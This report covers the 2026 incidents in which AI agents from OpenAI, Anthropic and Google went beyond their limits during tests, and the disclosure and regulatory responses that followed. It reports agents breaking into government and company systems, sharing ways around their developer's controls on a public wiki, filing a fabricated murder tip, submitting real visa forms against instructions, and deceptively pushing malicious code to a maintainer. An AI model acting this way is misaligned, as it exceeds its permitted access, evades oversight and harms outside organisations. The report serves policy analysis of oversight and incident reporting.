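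On 15 September ten House members, including the Republicans Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, appealed to the leaders of both parties in the House. They wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Over the previous two months, the developers had indeed decided what to publish and when. President Trump had argued a day earlier that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, and the Speaker cancelled the last day of votes, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

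### The December hearing

Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a joint hearing on 2 December. The committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) lists the hearing's subject as responding to "AI-enabled cyber incidents". The committee could have subpoenaed the developers, but the witnesses named in press accounts came from two policy groups, a research institute and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Members therefore could not put Casar's unanswered questions to the developers.

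Democrats used the hearing to promise investigations and new duties for AI companies from January, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Maxwell Frost of Florida said companies could not blame the strength or unpredictability of their models if they left gaps in their own systems. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours regulation, asked Congress to require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to the relevant federal regulators, and give independent evaluators the access they need.

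Republicans wanted to start with existing laws. Eric Burlison of Missouri asked where the laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers were inadequate. He also doubted the value of regulation that takes two or three years to write, because the technology would probably look entirely different by then. Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, suggested that private organisations might have to lead in improving safeguards, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

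Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued for relying on existing law. He said the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents resulted from human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He argued that the law can hold those people to a standard of reasonable care. He wanted the FTC to investigate developers' security practices under its existing powers. He was open to a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks if current law turned out to give developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm.

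Chilson is probably right about responsibility, because Anthropic's own account describes an open connection that neither company had checked. But relying on existing law is a problem because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and in many of the reported cases nobody had asked the agent to break into a real system. Hawley had suggested earlier in the year that Congress amend the act to make developers criminally liable.

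The other problem is that laws against theft and intrusion punish an act after somebody has discovered it, but do not require a developer to tell an agency that its model has broken into another company. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the breaches, so a prosecutor or the FTC would have had no complaint to investigate until Anthropic chose to disclose them. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, told the subcommittees that gaps in the current reporting requirements could prevent regulators from identifying threats across the private sector. He wanted the government to implement a 2022 law on incident reporting by critical infrastructure operators.

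Burlison's point about speed is a stronger objection to detailed technical standards than to a duty to report. A rule requiring developers to tell an agency when their models enter someone else's system would not need rewriting for each new model, though California's experience shows that legislators can still get the definition wrong.

There was some cooperation between the parties. In November Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had joined the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs in outlining a SAFE AI Act. It would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI in AI research, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. A new Congress convenes in January, and whoever chairs the Oversight Committee will be able to subpoena the logs that Casar could only request.

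## The Australian Medicare portal: a notice sent to a public mailbox

The Australian breach that Gottheimer, Lieu and Foushee cited in their September letter began in June 2026, when OpenAI was testing an internal research agent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it could not get these public statistics by the normal route, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the breach from an email almost three months later.

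Outsiders can follow this notice more closely than any other in the 2026 cases. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence, and on 23 November the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, arranges them into a timeline.

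The agent did little damage. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in the Cyprus Mail that the portal holds aggregated data on the use of health care, with no medical histories, claims or bank details. OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had reached parts of the portal's program files and settings, and a list of files. The agent had also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

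### Where the time went

| Interval | From | To | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 18 June: the agent enters the portal | 11 August: OpenAI finds the entry in its records | 54 | OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Services Australia |
| Notification delay | 11 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | 30 | OpenAI |
| Relay delay, first step | 10 September | 15 September: Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency | 5 | Services Australia, or OpenAI by writing to ASD as well |
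| Relay delay, second step | 15 September | 19 September: the prime minister's office hears | 4 | Australian officials |
| Public announcement | 19 September | 24 September | 5 | The government |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported 84 days, which is the sum of the first two intervals. That total uses American dates for June and August but Australian dates for September. The email arrived after 83 days if all the dates are American or all are Australian.

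OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the agent at the time. The company found the entry only because the Hugging Face breach in July had prompted it to search billions of old training and test runs. Services Australia's systems also missed the entry, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, wanted the investigation to find out why. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of Manifold Security called the slow detection on both sides the biggest lesson of the case. But OpenAI was better placed to notice, because it had a record of its own agent's actions, while the agency would have had to pick out one odd visitor to an old public website.

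Only OpenAI could have shortened the 30-day delay that followed. It told the government that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A developer needs to do some checking, because a mistaken notice would send an agency looking for a break-in that never happened. OpenAI was also finding many other cases, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

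This does not justify a month's delay. The email was brief and offered to provide supporting evidence later, so OpenAI could have sent a rougher version in August. Anthropic had notified its victims three days after identifying the July incidents. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability was real, so someone with worse intentions could also have exploited it while OpenAI checked its facts.

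Under a 72-hour rule that ran from discovery, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 14 August, 27 days before the email. If the rule ran from a confirmed finding, OpenAI could have argued that the 72 hours had not started while it was still validating what it had found.

Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the TechRadar opinion piece by the Mitiga executive. An agency with that policy would have had about a week after OpenAI's email before it started to lose its records of the break-in. Services Australia took most of that week to confirm the vulnerability.

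### The email and the mailbox

OpenAI's message arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, at an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours later, in what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. A sweep at the same time on Thursday should have caught it.

The following Monday, the cybersecurity team started checking whether the vulnerability was real, and its head, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about the potential flaw. Analysts worked through the night. On Tuesday, the team confirmed the flaw with help from the agency's penetration testers, who attack its systems to find weaknesses. The agency told ASD the same day.

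Services Australia therefore checked the facts before passing on the news, as OpenAI had done on a larger scale for a month. It could have called ASD on Friday afternoon, when it had the email but had not yet confirmed anything.

The wording may have contributed to this. OpenAI announced "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity", recommended that the responsible team investigate, and signed off with "Best". The message described what the model had done, but a hurried reader could have mistaken it for a routine bug report from an outsider. A subject line stating that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government server would have made the message harder to leave until Monday.

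OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) may explain why the company sent the notice to a public mailbox and why it waited to do so. The policy covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software. Staff first validate each finding, a security engineer reviews the report, and OpenAI then generally follows the recipient's procedure for receiving reports. That is good practice for a researcher who has found a bug, but OpenAI's agent had already exploited this one. The policy also lets OpenAI choose another route and inform government cybersecurity bodies, so it did not prevent the company from writing to ASD.

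Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the agency and called the way it gave notice "unacceptable", according to Information Age. His complaint about the delay is hard to dispute. On the
 second complaint, OpenAI can fairly answer that it wrote to an address the agency had set up for security reports, and that a busy agency should read such an inbox more than once a day. But OpenAI was reporting an intrusion into a foreign government's computer, and it could also have telephoned the agency or copied in ASD.

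### What officials knew before the announcement

The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email and four days after ASD, although several of them are responsible for handling such events. The news reached Albanese that weekend, and he then spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

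The text messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. OpenAI did not, and Albanese announced the breach in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. It was 24 September in Australia, 98 days after the break-in according to the dates in the table.

The government's first account needed correcting. Albanese mentioned three other public bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents might have used, and Marles described those contacts as "entirely normal" and said they involved only public information. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had retrieved configuration information and aggregate survey statistics from a Victorian health reporting system. It then disclosed that a model had worked out details of a New South Wales parks service database that the service had not meant to reveal. By early October,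 OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public. Marles's early reassurance was risky because he depended on what OpenAI had told him and on what investigators could establish in a few days.

### The parliamentary inquiry and the taskforce

OpenAI apologised publicly at the end of September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee on AI, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney on 6 October, less than two weeks after the announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to attend. Even so, Australian legislators questioned a senior executive in person, while Casar and his colleagues in Washington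 were still working from written replies.

Kwon did not defend the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also accepted that OpenAI should use channels that reach several parts of a government. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed with a member's suggestion that nobody might have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, since a company that wanted to hide the breach could probably have done so.

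He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. The company was extending its review back to November 2025 and spending more than US$500,000 a day on it, mostly on having its models read about 50 petabytes of data. Kwon said it had found no further cases in Australia. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

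Albanese had meanwhile set up a taskforce to review the breach urgently. It was to assess whether the government's procedures suit incidents caused by AI, advise whether anybody had committed an offence that the Australian Federal Police should investigate, and consider changes to the law. ASD was helping with a separate forensic investigation into which other systems the agents had affected. Neither appears to have published findings by the start of December.

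Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, which remains unresolved. Maurice Chiodo, an Australian mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should try enforcing such laws before writing new ones. A prosecution might deter carelessness, but the authorities learned of this breach only because OpenAI reported it.

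The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering a duty to report such incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome that duty. The law would have made little difference here unless it named a recipient as well as a deadline. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day at best, although Services Australia has a security operations centre staffed around the clock.

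### The German wiki

While OpenAI was still preparing its email to Services Australia, Reuters reported another incident that the company had not disclosed. In late May, OpenAI's agents had begun posting on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. During tests, they used it to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective counted roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages.

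Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks before the report appeared on 4 September, and had stayed quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The first visits to the wiki from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco came on 21 June and resembled a person's browsing. The agents' edits stopped the next day. The timing suggests that an employee had noticed by then, although it does not show that any manager had.

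People familiar with the matter also told Reuters that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate such activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, according to the Reuters story published by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.

The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged the episode. It said it had historically treated misalignment, its term for models acting against their intended goals or limits, as a research question. It announced security incidents promptly but saved misalignment for research publications. OpenAI did not consider the wiki activity a security incident and thought it resembled behaviour the company had already described.

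OpenAI had a point, because anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents did not need to break in. The company also disputed a King's College London researcher's description of the activity as a hacking attempt, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. But a moderator had to clean up after the agents, and they were sharing ways to escape their developer's controls. A regulator would want to know about that whether or not the site was open. OpenAI conceded that its "disclosure practices need to expand", LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reported.

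### OpenAI's disclosure policy of 16 September

Eleven days later, OpenAI published new rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company admitting that its disclosures until then had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case and ask for its disclosure. The safety and alignment teams work out what happened, what they still do not know and whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company. They then decide whether to publish and put the case on one of three tracks, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that may require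 notice to a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. The Medicare breach presumably would have too. The policy is therefore strictest about timing for incidents where speed matters least to outsiders. A public report may disclose within two weeks that a model hid a mistake from its user, but the policy sets no deadline for reporting a break-in at a government agency.

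Publishing such a case quickly could lead attackers to a flaw that the victim has not yet fixed, so it was sensible to leave the Medicare breach out of the six reports, six days after the email. But a private notice carries much less of that risk and could have its own short deadline. Kwon promised immediate notice, which went further than the published timetable, but only after the prime minister had complained.

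The policy is addressed to the public and does not commit OpenAI to telling any authority about incidents. The company was working on proposed ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, but an agency outside the US would still have to read OpenAI's website or wait for an email.

OpenAI makes most of the important decisions at its own discretion, including whether a case merits disclosure, which track it belongs on, and how long a slow investigation may last. The company described the six reports as an initial set rather than a full account of the cases it knew about, and the earliest dated from October 2025. It intends to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

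### Google's confirmation of the Gemini breaches

Google took a similar time, roughly four months, to acknowledge that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May 2026, during tests run by Irregular, the firm that had also tested Anthropic's models. It confirmed the breaches only after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that Irregular had informed it in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing*, so it had known for weeks when the newspaper published. A spokesperson said that Google had notified authorities, but there is no public indication of which ones or when. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said the company had made sure the three victims were aware, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Gemini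 Hacked Three Companies During An AI Security Test*. Irregular argued that the breaches came from the same fault in its tests that other developers had already reported, and were not a materially separate incident. That may be a fair account of the cause, but the earlier reports had not mentioned Google or its three victims.

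## The visa applications, the police tip and the White House demand for reports

Two weeks after the Australian government announced the Medicare breach, Anthropic told American authorities about incidents of its own. During tests, its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The damage was slight, but the disclosure led the White House to demand that all AI companies report such incidents immediately.

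Anthropic found these cases by widening a search of its records that it had begun in July. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), the company first concentrated on hacking tests that were supposed to run without internet access. It later added tests that use real websites, some training environments and its own staff's use of Claude.

### The two incidents

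On 18 July, during an automated test, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips from the public. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page had not described any suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* pointed out. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police centre that vets tips.

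One visa application came in May and 19 in August, all through the public form on the State Department's website, according to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic did not name the department in its report. It described an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. It also described a separate test in which Haiku 4.5 submitted forms despite an instruction to stop before the last step. Hoefer connects the visa applications with the first incident, which seems right, but readers have to match the two accounts themselves.

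| | Police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | One in May, 19 in August |
| Discovery by Anthropic | 28 September | Late September |
| Notice to the affected body | 7 October, according to the police | 8 October |
| Detection delay | 72 days | Four to five months for the first, three weeks to two months for the others |
| Notification delay | 9 days | Roughly one to two and a half weeks |

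The police dates come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). ITmedia dates Anthropic's notice to 8 October, after a technical review. The police say they met the company's representatives that day, so the two dates may refer to different contacts.

The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The total was 81 days, most of it before Anthropic detected the tip, but taking nine more days to report it was also slow for this kind of event. Anthropic could see from its records that the model had sent an invented sighting to a murder inquiry. It could not have known that a spam filter had stopped the tip, so detectives might have been following it up. In July Anthropic had notified three hacked organisations within three days of identifying the intrusions. It could have telephoned the Philadelphia police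 on 28 September and finished its review afterwards.

The visa applications were less urgent. The State Department had not processed any of them, and a department official said nobody had compromised or hacked its systems. Philadelphia police also found no unauthorised access, but objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide.

Anthropic considered all these cases much less serious than the July break-ins. It attributed most of them to "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. Based on the transcript of the police tip, the company thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anybody. Anthropic stopped that test, began changing its training, and cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards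 worked.

Anthropic published its report on Friday 9 October, a few hours after the police criticised the company, according to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese summary of a Washington Post story. The report also covered models that ran commands on a university's server and obtained public data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found in total. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the Nightingale Collective, which had counted the posts on the German wiki, called the disclosure insufficient and wanted a deeper investigation of the causes.

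Anthropic kept most of the affected organisations anonymous to protect their systems. This makes sense for a university with a flaw in its server, but it is a weaker reason for not naming the State Department, whose form worked as intended and whose officials were willing to discuss the matter with reporters the same day.

### The statement of 9 October

The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials that President Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office.

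Anthropic contacted the Force on 9 October, a day after it told the State Department. The Force responded with a public statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full. In it, the Force accused Anthropic of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It said it expected the company to be fully open with the affected bodies and the public immediately, and to provide "remediation services" to those bodies and to any Americans harmed.

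In the rest of the statement, the officials told all "SI companies" to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm, work with the owners of affected systems, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and introduce safeguards against a repetition. They called this process "not optional" and a "critical national security obligation". An FTC spokesman, Joe Gabriel Simonson, repeated the demand on X, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

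The statement leaves out most of what a company would need to comply. The officials did not define an incident or an SI company, so a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model cannot tell whether it is covered. "Immediately" could mean immediately after the event, its discovery or its confirmation, and those dates were months apart in both of Anthropic's cases. The officials also did not say who should receive reports. Anthropic reported directly to the Force, but a developer could reasonably think it should report to the affected agency or the FBI.

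The legal basis is even weaker. The officials cited the president's creation of the Force, a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, and the government's general responsibility to protect its systems and the public, but no statute or regulation. A federal official cannot impose a reporting duty on private companies just by announcing it, even if the duty is reasonable. The officials also named no penalty, writing only that late notice and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated".

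"Demand" is a more accurate word for the statement than "mandate", which Curi and colleagues use. They also describe the statement as a break with the administration's voluntary approach, and it was certainly a change of tone.

Anthropic was late, and the Force had reason to be annoyed. But the police did not know that a model had written the tip, and would probably never have found out if Anthropic had not told them. If the government publicly accuses a company of fraud on the day it reports, other companies that find similar events may decide they are better off keeping quiet.

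### The September accord

The memorandum in the statement appears to be the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that technology executives signed at a meeting with Trump on 29 September. Its signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works and fix any faults. An outside auditor would examine the systems, and each company's board would review the results. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes the commitments as voluntary. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation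 of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

That promise covers the State Department's website fairly well. But neither CBS News nor Hindustan Times lists a promise to tell the government when a model breaks the rules. An auditor who reports to a company's board can discover an incident without any government official learning of it. Companies outside the accord, including many smaller developers, had made no promises, although the Force addressed them too.

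Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Ten days later, his officials told the same companies that reporting was mandatory.

### Why officials called reporting "not optional"

One explanation is that the Force meant to hold the companies to the spirit of their promise. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said on 17 October that the administration was building on the accord and that the government had to turn its commitments into action. On this view, a company that had promised to prevent unintended access had little basis for objecting to disclosing when it had failed.

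Officials also believed that existing law let them punish the underlying conduct, even if they could not punish a failure to report it. "If your product does that, you are responsible", Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites. Five days earlier, Kupor had said that developers must notify the government when problems arise, and he had named product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws among the ways to hold them accountable, according to MeriTalk. He later said that the Force would coordinate with the Justice Department and the FTC and might also use the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

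Lawyers question how well those laws fit, because legislators wrote the rules on product liability and hacking without AI models in mind. For example, Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give the police a false report, but Geo News noted that the law applies to "a person". Haiku 4.5 is not a person, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the police tip when the model sent it.

The visa case raises a similar difficulty because the Force called the activity fraudulent, but fraud normally requires intent to deceive. Anthropic had intended the model to work on a practice form. The company may have been careless in leaving the real website within the model's reach, but that accusation would need a different law.

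Clayton himself nearly conceded that existing law did not require companies to report such events. Eight days after the Force called reporting "not optional", he gave the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting.

The demand could still affect companies' behaviour, because a developer that sells to the government or wants its help has good reason not to ignore the Director of National Intelligence. But officials can object to late notice only after they learn of the incident, and they often depend on the developer to tell them.

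### The reporting process and the 120-day limit

The Force held its first formal meeting in mid-October. It put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. The Force also adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

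Clayton called the reporting process a central priority. He wanted it to be timely and comprehensive, and to let companies and agencies coordinate their responses. The Force has 120 days to send recommendations to the president, which would make them due around 1 February 2027 if the period began on 4 October. The recommendations would not be binding, so a binding duty to report would take longer and probably require Congress to act.

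On 3 December officials met the six signatories and set dates for parts of the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

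These measures might prevent some incidents and help a company find others. But Reuters listed no date for a reporting process, and Michael does not appear to have published a design for one by then. Nearly two months after the Force demanded immediate reports, developers had some voluntary guidance but still had no federal form for the reports and no agreed definition of what to report under the demand.

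### The guidance of 16 October

A week after the Force's statement, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published a 14-page document with ten practices, mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The 2025 AI Action Plan had recommended that NIST bring AI into existing guidance on incident response, and the agencies drew on a May 2026 workshop, according to ExecutiveGov. To contain agents, the agencies recommend giving them no more access than a task requires, monitoring them closely, and restarting them after an incident only once the controls work.

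The agencies describe a control incident as involving "significant uninstructed actions" by one or more agents that break explicit or implicit limits, including limits concerning the task or human oversight. The National Law Review (2026) lists the document's examples outside computer security, which include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movement of physical equipment.

Hoefer points out that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. This makes the definition much wider than California's, which mostly depends on death, injury or enormous damage.

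The guidance also gives "near-miss" an unusual meaning. The term usually means an event that could have hurt somebody but did not. Under the guidance, an agent that does something significant outside its task has caused an incident even if no harm follows, because the test is whether the agent crossed a limit. A near-miss would be, for example, a monitor stopping an agent that was about to send an unauthorised payment.

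*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, uses "near miss" in its ordinary sense when it discusses the British AI Security Institute's tests from July. Agents took unauthorised actions outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. The article calls this a near miss because the institute found no resulting harm. Under the American definition, it would probably be a control incident, since the agent had already contacted a real person and tried to deceive them. Two organisations that both count near misses could therefore produce very different statistics.

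#### The meaning of "uninstructed"

The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that follow an attacker's planted commands or result from a back door deliberately built into the model.

This exclusion separates two problems with different remedies. If an attacker planted the commands, investigators need to find the attacker, warn other possible targets and stop the model from obeying text it should only read. If nobody gave the commands, the developer needs to find out why its model exceeded the task. Reports that mixed the two would make it harder to tell how often agents exceed their limits without an attacker. An attack by planted commands may still have to be reported as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

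But investigators seldom know the cause at the start. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article that makes this objection, published by BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security. During an incident, responders can see which account the agent used, what it was allowed to do and what it did, but usually not why. The objection is sound, even though it supports the company's case for its own products. The distinction is useful for sorting finished cases, but a developer should not delay its first notice while it looks for planted commands.

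#### Who should receive which report

The guidance separates reports the law already requires from those the agencies would like to receive. The table lists the recipients, based on the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The last column compares the advice with what Anthropic did about the visa applications a week before the agencies published the guidance.

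| Recipient | What the developer should send | Legal duty? | The visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Notice, with timelines and transcripts for their response teams | Only under a contract or another law | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October |
| CISA and law enforcement | Any report that existing law requires | Yes, where such a law applies | Probably nothing, because the department's systems were intact |
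| NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre | Details of control incidents and near-misses | No | No public sign of a report to either, though Anthropic briefed the White House |
| The public | Details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible" | Only where a law requires it | Anthropic's report of 9 October, without the department's name |

Besides covering any system the agent compromised, reports to NIST and the NSA should concentrate on what it did without permission and why, since an ordinary cybersecurity report would be most likely to omit that information. A report on the visa case would therefore explain why the practice form failed and why the model looked for the real one, as well as confirming that the State Department's systems were safe.

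According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the industry's main government contact for testing and research, and it works through voluntary agreements. Because cooperation is voluntary, developers may tell it things they would hesitate to tell a prosecutor, but it cannot make them supply what a report leaves out.

The advice to inform the public "as early as feasible" is looser than the Force's demand for "immediate and full transparency". It is also more practical, since a victim may need time to repair a flaw before the public hears of it. But a reluctant company could still delay considerably, because the company decides what is feasible.

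### Testing the definition on the visa applications

Most of the definition fits the visa case easily. The model was an agent working on a task that Anthropic had explicitly limited to a practice form. It crossed that limit by going to the real website, and there is no sign that an attacker directed it there. Hoefer concludes that the episode looks "a lot like" the kind of control incident in the guidance.

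Whether the incident was "significant" is debatable. The model submitted forms to a government body that decides who may enter the country, and models did so again in August, three months after the first application. A developer that cannot keep a test inside its practice environment has a significant problem, whether or not the forms are processed. Anthropic could argue that 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed, were too trivial to count, but that would consider only the consequences.

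If the visa applications were not significant enough to count as an incident, they were probably at least a near-miss, since they created a foreseeable risk of a more serious incident. The distinction hardly matters under the guidance, because NIST and the NSA want reports of both. It would matter much more if Congress copied the definition into a law that required reports only of incidents, because a developer could then withhold most of its embarrassing cases by deciding that they were insignificant.

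The police tip is harder to classify because, on a literal reading, Haiku 4.5 did what Anthropic asked. The company had told the model to invent tasks and carry them out on real pages. It had forbidden the model to log in or share personal information, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

But the guidance also covers implicit limits, and any sensible operator would assume that a test should not include inventing evidence in a murder case. The agencies also give an unauthorised message to an outsider as one of their examples. The tip should therefore count, although a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that it does not. Anthropic's written instructions were poor, and the company would have benefited from that if the definition had covered only breaches of written rules.

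### Criticism of the guidance

The guidance is voluntary, so a developer can ignore all ten practices without breaking the law. The Eurasia Review article calls it a starting point and proposes a short standard record for each event. The record would set out the agent's assignment and tools, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how the developer detected and stopped it, its effect on others, and the conditions for resuming the test. It would also separate what investigators observed from what they suspected about the agent's aims. That rule would have helped Anthropic in July, when it made confident claims about its models' beliefs that it later had to withdraw.

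The guidance may become less voluntary in practice. The National Law Review expects people to use it to judge whether a developer acted reasonably, even though it carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice. Its definitions may also appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A company that ignored the advice on notifying victims could then find it harder to defend itself in court. This would put some pressure on developers, but only after someone had been harmed, learned of it and sued.

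Congress is considering a narrower but firmer rule. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The final text's definition of a security incident would determine whether the rule covers a case like the visa applications.

#### The people on the receiving end

The Mitiga executive's article in TechRadar criticises the guidance for addressing developers and neglecting those harmed by their agents. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, and about half of these actions reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an advanced agent at the time, so the guidance's main advice was not addressed to them.

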